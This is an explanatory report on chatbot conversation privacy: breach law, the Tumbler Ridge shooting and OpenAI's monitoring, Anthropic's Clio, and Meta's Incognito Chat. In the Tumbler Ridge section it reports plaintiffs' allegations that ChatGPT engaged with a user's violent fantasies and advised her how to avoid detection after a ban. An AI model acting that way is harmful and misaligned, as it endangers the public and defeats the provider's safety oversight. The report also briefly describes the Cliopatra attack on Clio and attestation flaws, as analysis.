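In its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante found that OpenAI had broken Article 33 of the GDPR by failing to notify it of the breach. The fine also covered OpenAI's legal basis for training, its privacy notices, its lack of age checks, and its failure to run an earlier information campaign as instructed.

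On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision against OpenAI because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction when it issued it. The Garante had opened its formal sanctions procedure in January 2024, when OpenAI did not yet have a recognized EU base. On February 15, 2024, the Irish regulator confirmed that OpenAI's Irish subsidiary qualified as one. The court held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland because it had not yet reached a final decision, which came that November.

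The Garante had argued that only continuing violations move to the new regulator, while completed ones, such as a missed deadline, stay with the original regulator. It relied on a 2019 opinion in which the EU's data protection board wrote that changes of jurisdiction "mainly" concern continuing violations. The court took "mainly" to mean only that these are the most common cases. That reading is persuasive, because an investigation into a completed violation can also last long enough for a company to open an office elsewhere.

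The court never decided whether OpenAI should have reported the bug. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* notes that the court treated all the other grounds of appeal as "absorbed" by the first. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) argues that the practical result is equivalent to a defeat on the merits. That is true of the fine, but the ruling does not change the duty to notify. If a similar bug occurred today, OpenAI would have to consider reporting it to Ireland's regulator within 72 hours.

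### How US state laws depend on lists

Every US state has a breach notification law, and most of them grew out of concern about identity theft. They typically apply when someone obtains a resident's name together with an item listed in the law, such as a Social Security number, a driver's license number, or a card number with its security code. A conversation about an affair or a debt contains no listed item unless the user typed one of those numbers.

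California's breach law has one of the longer lists of covered data, including medical information, health insurance information, and biometric and genetic data. Medical information covers a person's medical history and mental or physical condition, so a conversation about depression should qualify. The law covers these items only when they are combined with the person's first name or initial and last name. It covers an email address only when combined with a password or security answer that opens an online account.

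Since January 1, 2026, companies have had 30 days from discovering a breach to notify affected Californians. They can take longer if a police investigation requires it or if they need time to establish what happened. If a breach affects more than 500 residents, the company must send the attorney general a sample notice within 15 days of notifying them.

Ohio's list is much shorter and leaves out medical information. It covers Social Security numbers, driver's license or state identity card numbers, and account or card numbers with any code needed to use them. Ohio requires notice only when the breach creates a material risk of identity theft or other fraud, and it gives companies 45 days to send it.

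New York's law comes closer to covering chatbot conversations. Emmert (2026), in *HIPAA Update*, reports that the state now has a 30-day notification deadline and has added medical history and health insurance identifiers to its list of protected data. The law also accepts any identifier that points to a person, so it can apply even if no name was lost.

Some states have separate laws on health data. OpenAI's health notice says that information in its product may come under Washington's My Health My Data Act and a similar law in Nevada. These laws mainly govern consent, sharing and deletion, while the states' general breach laws cover breach notices.

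### One leak under each law

Suppose a provider discovers at 9 a.m. on March 2, 2026, that an outsider has copied 40,000 unencrypted conversations about depression, one per user. Each conversation includes the user's email address but no identity numbers. The account records, which hold names and passwords, were not copied. Of the users, 900 live in one US state and 39,100 live in the EU.

The table covers three possible states and three types of product. It gives the latest dates allowed, although most of these laws also forbid unnecessary delay.

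| Law | Situation | Who must hear | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Any chatbot | The lead EU regulator, or one in each affected country if the provider has no EU office | March 5, 9 a.m. |
| GDPR | Any chatbot | The 39,100 EU users | No fixed date, but without undue delay |
| HIPAA | Consumer chatbot | Nobody | – |
| HIPAA | Chatbot run for a hospital, with the 900 as its patients | The hospital | May 1 |
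| HIPAA | Same | The patients, HHS and local media, from the hospital | June 30, if the provider tells it on May 1 |
| FTC rule | General chatbot with no health product | Probably nobody | – |
| FTC rule | Health product that imports medical records | The 900 users, the FTC and local media | May 1 |
| New York law | The 900 live there | The 900 users and state authorities | April 1 |
| California law | The 900 live there | Only users whose full name appears with the conversation; the attorney general if there are more than 500 | April 1 for users; 15 days later for the attorney general |
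| Ohio law | The 900 live there | Nobody | – |

The provider should notify the EU users because the leak reveals a mental health condition and links it to an address that often identifies its owner. The Commission's proposal would hardly change this case. The breach would still be high-risk, and the provider would have to notify the regulator by 9 a.m. on March 6 instead of March 5. The GDPR also protects people whom users mention, such as the manager who drinks. The provider probably can't reach him, so he may learn of the breach only through a public announcement.

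In California, the provider would have to search the leaked text for names. If 400 of the 900 users had signed a draft letter in full, it would have to notify those 400 but not the attorney general, because the number is below the threshold. Lawyers could dispute whether an email address such as jane.smith@example.com counts as a name, since it contains a first and last name. If the intruder had also taken working passwords, all 900 users would be entitled to a notice, even though a stolen password can be changed quickly, unlike the exposure of a user's depression, which can't be undone.

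The name requirement made more sense for identity theft, since a thief needs a name to open a bank account. Blackmail requires only embarrassing information and a way to contact the victim, and this leak exposed both.

If the 900 live in Ohio and used a general chatbot, the provider may have to notify the 39,100 people in Europe but none of the 900. It would probably notify them anyway, because news of the breach would spread. A provider whose users were all in Ohio would not face that pressure, but it would still have to consider the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. FTC staff said in 2022 that failing to disclose a breach can sometimes violate the act, though the act sets no deadline and does not specify who must be notified.

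### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is already using that general power to examine AI companies. In *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas, which were part of an investigation it began that summer. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

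A subpoena is a demand for information and doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. But it can obtain evidence that users and outside researchers cannot, such as deletion records or a list of staff who opened conversations. If a provider had promised to delete chats within 30 days but kept them for a year, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive without waiting for a leak. It would have a much weaker case against a provider that had openly said it would keep everything.

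### Proposals for new law

The most direct way to close the US gap is to extend the medical rules. The lawyer Bryan Rotella calls for a "HIPAA for AI" in an opinion article for The Hill, republished by QOSHE as *AI's privacy tipping point* (2026). It would require companies to treat prompts as private by default, obtain informed consent in plain language, and disclose breaches. Rotella was responding to the *Heppner* ruling, in which a judge refused to treat a defendant's Claude conversations as privileged.

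Copying HIPAA would give the 900 users a right to notice wherever they lived. It would not solve the problem Rotella starts from, because HIPAA lets hospitals hand over records under a court order. HIPAA also sets no maximum retention period, and it exempts de-identified data, although removing identifiers is a weak safeguard for free text. Emmert cites New York University research in which a language model, using clinical notes without any HIPAA identifiers, raised the risk of re-identifying patients to 37 times the baseline. The absolute risk may still be small, but the notes were less anonymous than the exemption implies.

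A law limited to health would also require the provider to decide which conversations are about health. A hospital can treat everything in a patient's file as medical, but a chatbot user may ask for a soup recipe and mention in the next line that they have stopped eating. Software would have to analyze every conversation to sort them. Covering all conversations, as Rotella proposes for prompts, would avoid that problem but would also regulate many harmless records.

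The proposed Health Information Privacy Reform Act is narrower and would extend HIPAA-style duties to health apps and wearable devices. The American Medical Association wrote to Congress in April 2026 to ask for stronger disclosure, oversight and security requirements for health chatbots, according to Healthcare Brew. Since November 2025, Apple has required app developers to get users' explicit permission before sharing their data with another company's AI. Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash, responded with a sign-up notice that names OpenAI and Anthropic as possible recipients of users' messages. Its previous policy mentioned outside partners but didn't name those two.

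The Consumer Federation of America published the People-First Chatbot Bill in early 2026 as a model for lawmakers to adopt, with endorsements from dozens of civil society groups. According to Zweifel-Keegan, its privacy provisions raise questions about the use of conversations for other purposes, users' access to their own logs, advertising based on what a chatbot infers, and the sale or sharing of logs, including with governments. The bill would address some harms that occur without a breach. Zweifel-Keegan says the data is hard to define, because a rule covering only "inputs" and "outputs" could miss the hidden steps and stored inferences between them.

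These proposals do little to reduce the amount of data held unless they also limit storage. Christakis makes this objection in the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, arguing that breach notification is necessary but comes after a more important decision about how much sensitive data to retain and in what form. The study's 19 recommendations combine legal and operational rules with technical design, and would refine existing law rather than replace it.

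The FTC faced the same objection when it amended its health rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation asked it to require retention limits and deletion. The agency agreed that companies should limit what they keep, but did not add the requirement, saying the rule was about notification. It added that companies can avoid the cost of notices by holding less unsecured data. Only companies the rule covers have that incentive, and they can also avoid notices by encrypting the data and keeping all of it.

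In *Beyond HIPAA*, an EPIC report, Geoghegan, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) propose allowing companies to collect, disclose and retain personal information only as strictly necessary for the product or service a person has requested. They also want to ban the sale of sensitive health data. They count a breach as a health harm in itself, because it can cause anxiety and make people reluctant to seek care, so they have good reason to prefer preventing breaches to notifying people afterwards.

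The GDPR already has a similar principle, but it has not produced clear retention periods. ChatGPT and Claude operate in the EU, and both keep ordinary chats until the user deletes them. Of the five health products Christakis examined, only Perplexity's publicly stated, and only in part, how long it kept uploaded health data and conversations. Those products were available only in the United States, so European law could not have forced them to do better.

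"Strictly necessary" is also harder to define for a chatbot than for a shop. A user who wants to reopen a conversation after three years has requested three years of storage. To protect people who forget about old conversations, lawmakers could require automatic deletion after a fixed period unless the user chooses to keep a chat. Providers and regulators could still disagree about how EPIC's standard applies to copies kept to detect misuse. Users do not request those copies, but a provider could say that it cannot offer the service safely without them.

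## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the case for monitoring conversations

OpenAI's safety monitoring flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar eight months before she carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. The company banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but did not contact the police until after the shooting. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and wounded 27 people before killing herself.

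The shooter's conversations contained a real warning, which makes the case a strong argument for monitoring. But OpenAI already had those conversations, so the case is a weaker argument for keeping everyone's conversations longer.

### What OpenAI knew

Sixteen days after the shooting, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, how the company had handled the shooter's account. An automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned her but did not tell the police, because it did not find the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral.

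*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the law firm Edelson's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact Canadian police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. In a complaint filed on December 8, people now suing the company allege that a team of threat-assessment and counterterrorism specialists urged it to report the account. The plaintiffs say its leaders refused because the police would then have seen what ChatGPT had been telling a teenager about mass murder, according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026).

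No court has tested these claims. A company afraid of liability and a company applying a strict threshold would both have stayed silent, so the decision alone does not show the motive, but internal messages or testimony might.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened another account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but O'Leary says the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. The plaintiffs allege that she told ChatGPT why OpenAI had closed her previous account, and that the chatbot advised her how to avoid detection. If so, OpenAI could have caught her return from the live conversation, without an archive.

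### How a monitoring pipeline works

In OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company describes its process for finding and handling potential violence. A conversation can pass through five stages:

1. Software scans what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers and tools that compare files with known illegal ones.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation in context, including the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's behavior. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on.
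3. If the user has committed a serious violation, OpenAI closes the account, bans the person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.
4. Investigators look more closely at the few cases that suggest serious harm in the real world, using structured criteria to judge the risk.
5. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

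In Van Rootselaar's case, OpenAI's software and reviewers found the dangerous account. The company decided not to call the police, and then failed to recognize her when she came back. Keeping hundreds of millions of other people's chats for longer would not have fixed either problem.

Each task in the pipeline needs different records. The periods below are estimates based on what each task involves, not any provider's rules.

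| Task | What the provider needs | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a live message | The message and the rest of the open conversation | Seconds, until the reply goes out |
| Reviewing a flag | The flagged conversation and its context | Days or weeks, plus time for an appeal |
| Linking accounts over months | Email address, phone number, device details, and the date and reason for a ban | A year or more |
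| Preserving evidence | Everything in the accounts concerned, and a record of what staff decided | Until the police and courts have finished, often years |

Short retention is hardest to defend in a case that falls between the first two rows of the table. OpenAI points out that a message may look harmless alone but form part of a worrying pattern across several conversations. If a user asks general questions about shootings in March and then asks about a particular school in September, a classifier that sees only the current chat can't detect the change. The provider needs some record of the March conversation, though a short summary of the concern could be enough, rather than the full text. That summary would also be a record of the user's state of mind, and it could be wrong.

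Linking accounts requires less text but more identifying information. A provider could store a banned user's email address and phone number in scrambled form and compare them with those of each new user. Someone with a new email address and phone number would still get through. OpenAI has not explained how Van Rootselaar got through.

Preserving evidence requires keeping the most text, but from the fewest people. If OpenAI had erased everything from the shooter's first account 30 days after banning it, the police would have found nothing from that account in February. It isn't clear which rule kept the text from being deleted. OpenAI may keep flagged material longer for security, but the court order in the New York Times case, also in force that June, barred it from deleting ChatGPT conversations.

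### Why an accurate classifier flags mostly harmless people

More than a billion people use AI chatbots every week, according to *The Battle Over Your Chatbot Logs* (2026), a conference program from IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. At that scale, even a tiny error rate produces a large number of errors.

Suppose one provider has a billion weekly users, and 1,000 of them are planning a serious attack. Its classifier flags 99% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. Each week it flags

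1,000 × 0.99 = 990 planners

and

999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000 harmless users.

The chance that a flagged person is planning an attack is therefore

990 ÷ (990 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.1%,

or about one in 1,000. The classifier is right about 99.9% of users, and yet almost everyone it flags is harmless, because harmless users outnumber planners by a million to one. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, the provider needs about 2,100 people working 40 hours a week.

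Reviewers remove most of the errors. Suppose they refer 90% of the flagged planners and 1% of the flagged harmless people to the police. The police then receive 891 reports about planners and about 10,000 about harmless people, or about 11 harmless people for every planner.

The provider could make the classifier stricter. Suppose it wrongly flags only one harmless user in 100,000 but catches only half the planners. With the same reviewers, the police receive 450 reports about planners and about 100 about harmless users. Police question far fewer innocent people, but the provider misses 550 planners instead of 109. No setting avoids both kinds of error, and the choice depends on how many wrongful police visits are acceptable for each attack that might be prevented.

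These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be worse. If there were ten planners instead of 1,000, the original classifier would flag about 100,000 harmless people for each planner. The calculation also assumes that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the software's, but if the classifier wrongly flags a crime novelist's draft, a tired reviewer may well mistake it for a real plan too.

Outsiders can't replace the invented numbers with real ones. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* finds that providers' referral criteria, volumes and error rates are almost entirely hidden from the public. O'Leary promised work on transparency about OpenAI's reports to police. A count of referrals would help, but the most useful figure would be the share that police considered justified after investigating.

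### OpenAI's looser rules for calling the police

Before the shooting, OpenAI's published policy was to report threats against others to the police when they were imminent and serious. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* describes a small team that reviewed plans to harm others and could ban accounts or pass a case to the police. OpenAI handled conversations about suicide separately, by directing users to sources of help.

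Imminence is a poor test for reporting a chatbot conversation, because a person can plan an attack for months without mentioning a date. According to O'Leary, OpenAI's criteria now account for users who never mention a target, a weapon or a time, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

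In her letter, she says only that OpenAI brought in the experts "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. The date matters because if OpenAI loosened its criteria before February 10, it had a record of a banned account that it would have reported to the police under the new rules, and did not review it again.

Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that in March Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether it should go to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). A provider can do this only if it has kept the flagged text, which is a good reason to keep it. But in the example above, a year's flags would number about 52 million. Rechecking only the far fewer flags that had reached an in-depth investigation would be more practical,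 and would have included Van Rootselaar's account if the plaintiffs are right that OpenAI's specialists examined it.

OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of its automated thresholds. It agreed to include Canadian mental health and legal experts in the office that assesses threats, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*.

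Looser reporting criteria will produce both more useful reports and more mistaken ones. In Strasbourg, France, a chatbot conversation led to an armed police call-out. Such a call-out can be dangerous for someone who was joking, writing fiction or having a breakdown. A company that worries only about another Tumbler Ridge will underestimate this danger, because a police visit that frightens a user rarely becomes international news.

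Two people died in the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The suspect's ChatGPT conversations became evidence after the attack, but nobody had acted on them beforehand. Investigators can use a log even if the provider's software did not flag it, so a log's value as evidence does not prove that monitoring would have prevented the crime.

### Whether the law should require a report

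Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, asked in May 2026 what legal duty organizations should have to disclose risks to the authorities, and said the answer might lead to amendments, according to paNOW's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds* (2026). He was presenting his findings that OpenAI had broken privacy law in developing ChatGPT. The question is significant coming from a privacy regulator, because a reporting duty would require companies to disclose private conversations.

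US law already requires providers to report child sexual abuse images they find. A duty to report threats would be much harder to apply because providers would have to predict whether the author of a violent message will act, whereas an abusive image is illegal whoever sends it.

Therapists make such predictions. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask more questions before breaking confidentiality, whereas an OpenAI reviewer reads a transcript from a stranger who may be lying about their age, country or intentions.

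In *Closing the Reporting Gap*, Van Dort (2026) argues for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats. The best reason for one is that providers have a conflict of interest. Reporting a user may reveal that the provider's chatbot encouraged them, but not reporting may let someone die. A legal standard would leave less room for that conflict to affect the decision, whether or not it influenced OpenAI in 2025.

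Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. The bill would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and impose duties on chatbot services as well as social media, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Chatbot companies would have to act "responsibly" and have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, as The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) explains. The commission would also issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

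Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* notes that the government would settle key details of the bill in later regulations. An Epoch Times opinion article objects that the bill's unclear duties and its penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue would push companies to do more than the law requires.

The base-rate example supports that objection. If a company can be fined for a missed threat but not for a mistaken report, it will save money by setting a low threshold for reporting and leaving the police to check the reports. The commission could reduce the problem by auditing mistaken reports as well as missed threats, and by protecting companies that made a reasonable decision based on what they knew.

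A reporting duty also raises constitutional questions. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), an official statement on the bill and the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, lists free expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights involved. A law authorizing a search must not intrude on privacy more than is reasonably necessary. Guidelines that cover specific threats would be easier to defend under that test than an instruction to scan for anything violent.

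In September, after details of the conversations began to emerge, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that fall. Karadeglija (2026) notes in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* that it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law.

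Requiring providers to report what they see in conversations could discourage them from looking, because the easiest way to comply would be to build a service whose conversations they can't read.

### How the conversations became public

Victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California, and school staff and students filed 30 more in September (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had abandoned mediation, in his view. Mediation is usually confidential, so a settlement might have kept the conversations out of public view.

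The province sued on its own behalf later that month. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that Sharma said OpenAI had refused the province's request for the chat history. In its complaint, the province argues that a single phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the shooting. That is possible, but it depends on what officers would have found and what they had the power to do eight months before the attack. OpenAI wants the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims so that they can be tried in British Columbia, partly because the case involves local policing, mental health care and gun regulation.

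By the fall, the plaintiffs had the logs and wanted to quote them publicly. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to keep the logs sealed. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the material by December 8, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She kept only a narrow part sealed, including advice on making weapons and explosives.

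Corley rejected each of OpenAI's privacy arguments. OpenAI cited the RCMP's investigation, but the RCMP had not asked her to seal anything. It also cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the province wanted the logs released, and in more than a month no person or organization there had claimed a privacy interest. Some people Van Rootselaar wrote about may not have known they could claim one.

OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law that limits when providers may disclose the contents of users' communications. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. Her finding is limited to the arguments OpenAI made. If other courts go further and decide that the act does not cover chatbots, all ChatGPT users would lose one of the few legal limits on disclosing their conversations to outsiders.

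Without the logs, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it saw no imminent planning. The logs also contain ChatGPT's side of the conversation. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT engaged with Van Rootselaar's fantasies of mass violence for more than a year, an allegation about OpenAI's product as well as its reviewers. Corley similarly refused to redact sexual content because a central issue in the case is how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

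If a provider could erase such conversations soon after banning someone, it could erase the evidence of its own mistakes. That is a good reason to keep complete logs for several years when an account is banned for violence, and to let few people open them. The provider would not have to keep everyone else's logs. However, this rule would not preserve the logs of accounts nobody flagged. Much of Van Rootselaar's second account may have survived only because she did not delete it.

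### The case for keeping less

People who favor longer retention can point to a specific group of victims, but the people harmed by too much monitoring are harder to identify, and some leave no record.

A man with intrusive thoughts about hurting his baby, a recognized symptom of some anxiety disorders, might have no wish to act on them but be too ashamed to ask a doctor about them. He might ask a chatbot instead, but if he thinks the question could bring the police to his home, he may not ask anyone. Nobody can count the conversations this fear prevents. Publishing the criteria for referring conversations to police would help a little, because he could see that a frightened question differs from a plan, but it would also teach dangerous users what to avoid.

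Strict monitoring may also drive away some of the people it aims to find. Someone planning an attack can run an openly available model on their own computer, where no provider checks the conversation. Monitoring can still be useful because many people don't take precautions. Van Rootselaar, for example, continued using ChatGPT after OpenAI banned her. But the benefit of each additional month of storage probably falls as the most careful users leave.

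A store of conversations flagged by monitoring is also unusually attractive to thieves, because the provider's software has already done the sorting. In an ordinary archive, a thief would have to search through recipes and homework to find material for blackmail. In the base-rate example, nearly all the people whose conversations were flagged would be harmless.

The Tumbler Ridge shooting shows that keeping a conversation can be worth these drawbacks when it contains a real warning. It is a much weaker reason to keep other conversations, especially if the provider can check them as they happen.

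### Keeping only part of the record

A provider can delete ordinary conversations quickly and keep only the flagged ones. This approach would have preserved the conversations that led OpenAI to ban Van Rootselaar in June 2025, and it would let the company recheck old cases after changing its rules. The approach fails when the flagging software misses a gradual pattern, because the early conversations are deleted before anyone recognizes their importance.

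The store of flagged conversations would still be large. A provider that flagged a million conversations a week and kept each for two years would hold about 104 million. It could shrink the store considerably by deleting a conversation soon after a reviewer dismisses the flag.

Another option is to delete the text but keep the safety scores for several years, as Anthropic may do. Scores take up little space and can show that an account has triggered the same filter every week for months. A thief would also learn less from a score than from a conversation about violence or abuse.

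But a reviewer who sees only a score of 0.94 for "violence" cannot tell whether the user was planning an attack or writing a murder mystery. The user can't clear their name either, and Solomon's request to reassess old messages would have been impossible to fulfill with only scores. Scores are useful for deciding whose new conversations to review more closely, but they are a poor basis for banning someone or calling the police.

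A provider can also study conversations in bulk without having staff read them. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced in *Clio* (2024). It works in stages:

1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details.
2. Software converts the descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones together.
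3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, and the system discards groups that are too small.
4. Another model checks the summaries for private information, and the system arranges the remaining groups by topic for staff to browse.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can describe what large numbers of people are doing, but the test did not measure whether it can find one dangerous person.

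Clio revealed a coordinated network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although each conversation looked harmless on its own. It also helped Anthropic find errors in its classifiers, which had flagged job seekers asking for help with their résumés. Correcting such errors reduces the number of harmless users whose conversations reach a reviewer.

Anthropic later used Clio to study how people use Claude at work and for emotional support. In the 2025 study of emotional support, 2.9% of conversations were for purposes such as counseling, coaching or companionship. Clio let researchers measure some of the most private uses of a chatbot without reading the conversations.

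Clio relies on several models to each remove private information, with no mathematical guarantee that they will. *Cliopatra* (2026) describes an attack in which someone plants chats written so that Clio groups them with a target's conversation and reveals details from it in the summary. In tests on synthetic medical chats, an attacker who knew the target's basic demographics and one symptom recovered the target's medical history in 39% of cases. The attacker also has to see Clio's summaries, so Anthropic can reduce the risk by limiting access to them.

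Google researchers designed a stricter alternative, *Urania* (2025), which uses differential privacy. This technique adds a calculated amount of random noise so that the results are almost the same with or without any one conversation. This limits what an attacker can learn about a person, but also hides topics that only a few people discuss.

Aggregate analysis is a poor tool for finding a lone attacker. Clio discards small groups to protect individuals, and a teenager planning a school shooting may be in a very small group. A provider can use Clio to find kinds of violent conversation that its filters miss, then improve the filters that check live messages. Clio needs readable text only while it runs, so a provider could analyze each month's conversations, keep the summaries and delete the conversations.

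## Chat services built so that the provider cannot read the conversation

A provider can read a conversation before deleting it, even if it deletes it quickly. On May 13, 2026, Meta launched Incognito Chat, a mode on WhatsApp and in the Meta AI app that it designed so that it could not read the conversations. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* says that nobody, "not even Meta", can read these chats and that the service does not save them. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* calls it the first mass-market case of confidentiality that rests on a system's design instead of a company's promise. A zero data retention contract depends on the provider keeping its promise, which Fireworks failed to do for Notion.

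Incognito Chat relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer meant to keep out even the machine's operator. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) also uses one, and explains that other techniques for hiding prompts from the server either make the answers worse or run several orders of magnitude slower.

### The path of a message

Incognito Chat runs on a system called Private Processing, which already summarized WhatsApp messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper the company updated in October 2026, describes how the system works. Suppose the woman who needs a letter about depression treatment uses it:

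1. Her phone obtains an anonymous credential. This works like a ticket, showing that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app but not whose app it is. It is good for a limited number of uses.
2. The phone encrypts a connection request and sends it to a relay run by Fastly, an outside company. Fastly can see her internet address but not the contents. It removes the address and forwards the request to Meta, which picks a server without knowing who is asking.
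3. The server returns signed evidence of which software it is running. Her phone checks the evidence and refuses to connect if anything is wrong.
4. The phone and the protected area agree on a temporary key that nobody else holds, and the phone encrypts her request with it.
5. The software in the protected area decrypts the request, and the model writes the letter there.
6. The server encrypts the reply and sends it back. It writes neither the request nor the reply to storage.

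The server keeps nothing, so the phone must resend the whole conversation with each new question. Closing the app or locking the phone ends the session and removes its context, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026).

The relay makes it hard to target one person. Nothing in the connection request identifies this woman, so a Meta employee who had secretly taken over one server could not steer her chats to it. After the server is chosen, however, some features send messages to it directly, which can reveal her internet address to Meta. WIRED's *WhatsApp Adds Meta AI Chats That Are Built to Be Fully Private* reports that WhatsApp can also see that an account has used Incognito Chat. Meta may therefore know that she talked to its assistant, but not what she said.

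Web search is an exception. If a question needs recent information, the model writes a search query that leaves the protected area as plain text and passes through Meta's ordinary systems to a search company. Meta does not attach the user's identity, and it allows at most five queries per prompt, each of up to 100 characters. But a query could still identify someone, since 100 characters is enough to name an employer, a small town and an illness. Users can see the queries and turn search off, though WIRED says it is on by default.

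### How the phone checks the server

The check in step 3, called remote attestation, begins when the server starts up. Its AMD processor calculates a fingerprint of the loaded software, and any change to the software would change the fingerprint. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key derived from a secret built into the chip, and AMD's certificates show that the key is genuine. The signed report must include a random number the phone has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The phone also requires proof that Cloudflare, another outside company, has recorded the fingerprint in a log that Meta can add to but not delete from.

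Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. Meta could write server software that copied every chat, and a phone would accept it if Meta had logged it properly. As a safeguard, researchers could then obtain the program and discover the copying. Meta releases its programs to "eligible" researchers, sometimes after a delay of about 90 days when they contain unpublished security fixes. It keeps the models and their standing instructions private. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) also found that researchers could not rebuild the software from public source code at the time, which makes a hidden fault harder to find.

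It is also unclear how well the log worked at launch. TechRepublic reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of it in May 2026 and found 30 still at their first entry and 10 not yet set up. Meta says it publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours, and each new signature from Cloudflare raises a counter, so at least one section should have kept advancing. Secorizon may have looked at sections that Meta doesn't use, since the white paper names only 12. The finding raises doubts about whether outsiders could have detected an attempt by Meta to read chats, though, as TechRepublic notes, it does not show that Meta could read them.

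### What the auditors found

Meta paid two security firms to examine Private Processing before it launched the first features. Hess and colleagues, six consultants from Trail of Bits, spent a total of 12 working weeks on it. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a 115-person-day review of the message summaries. The two firms listed 49 problems between them, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

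Hess and colleagues found no indication that Meta could see user data during processing or kept it afterwards. But eight of their 28 findings were high-severity, and Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains how some of them could have defeated the whole design. In one, the server loaded some settings after the processor had taken its fingerprint. A Meta insider could have used those settings to load a program that copied every message, and the phone would still have received a valid fingerprint.

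Another flaw was that the signed reports did not yet contain the phone's random number. An attacker who stole a server's report and keys in a brief break-in could therefore have set up a fake server anywhere and presented the same report indefinitely to every phone that connected. Meta fixed both flaws before launch.

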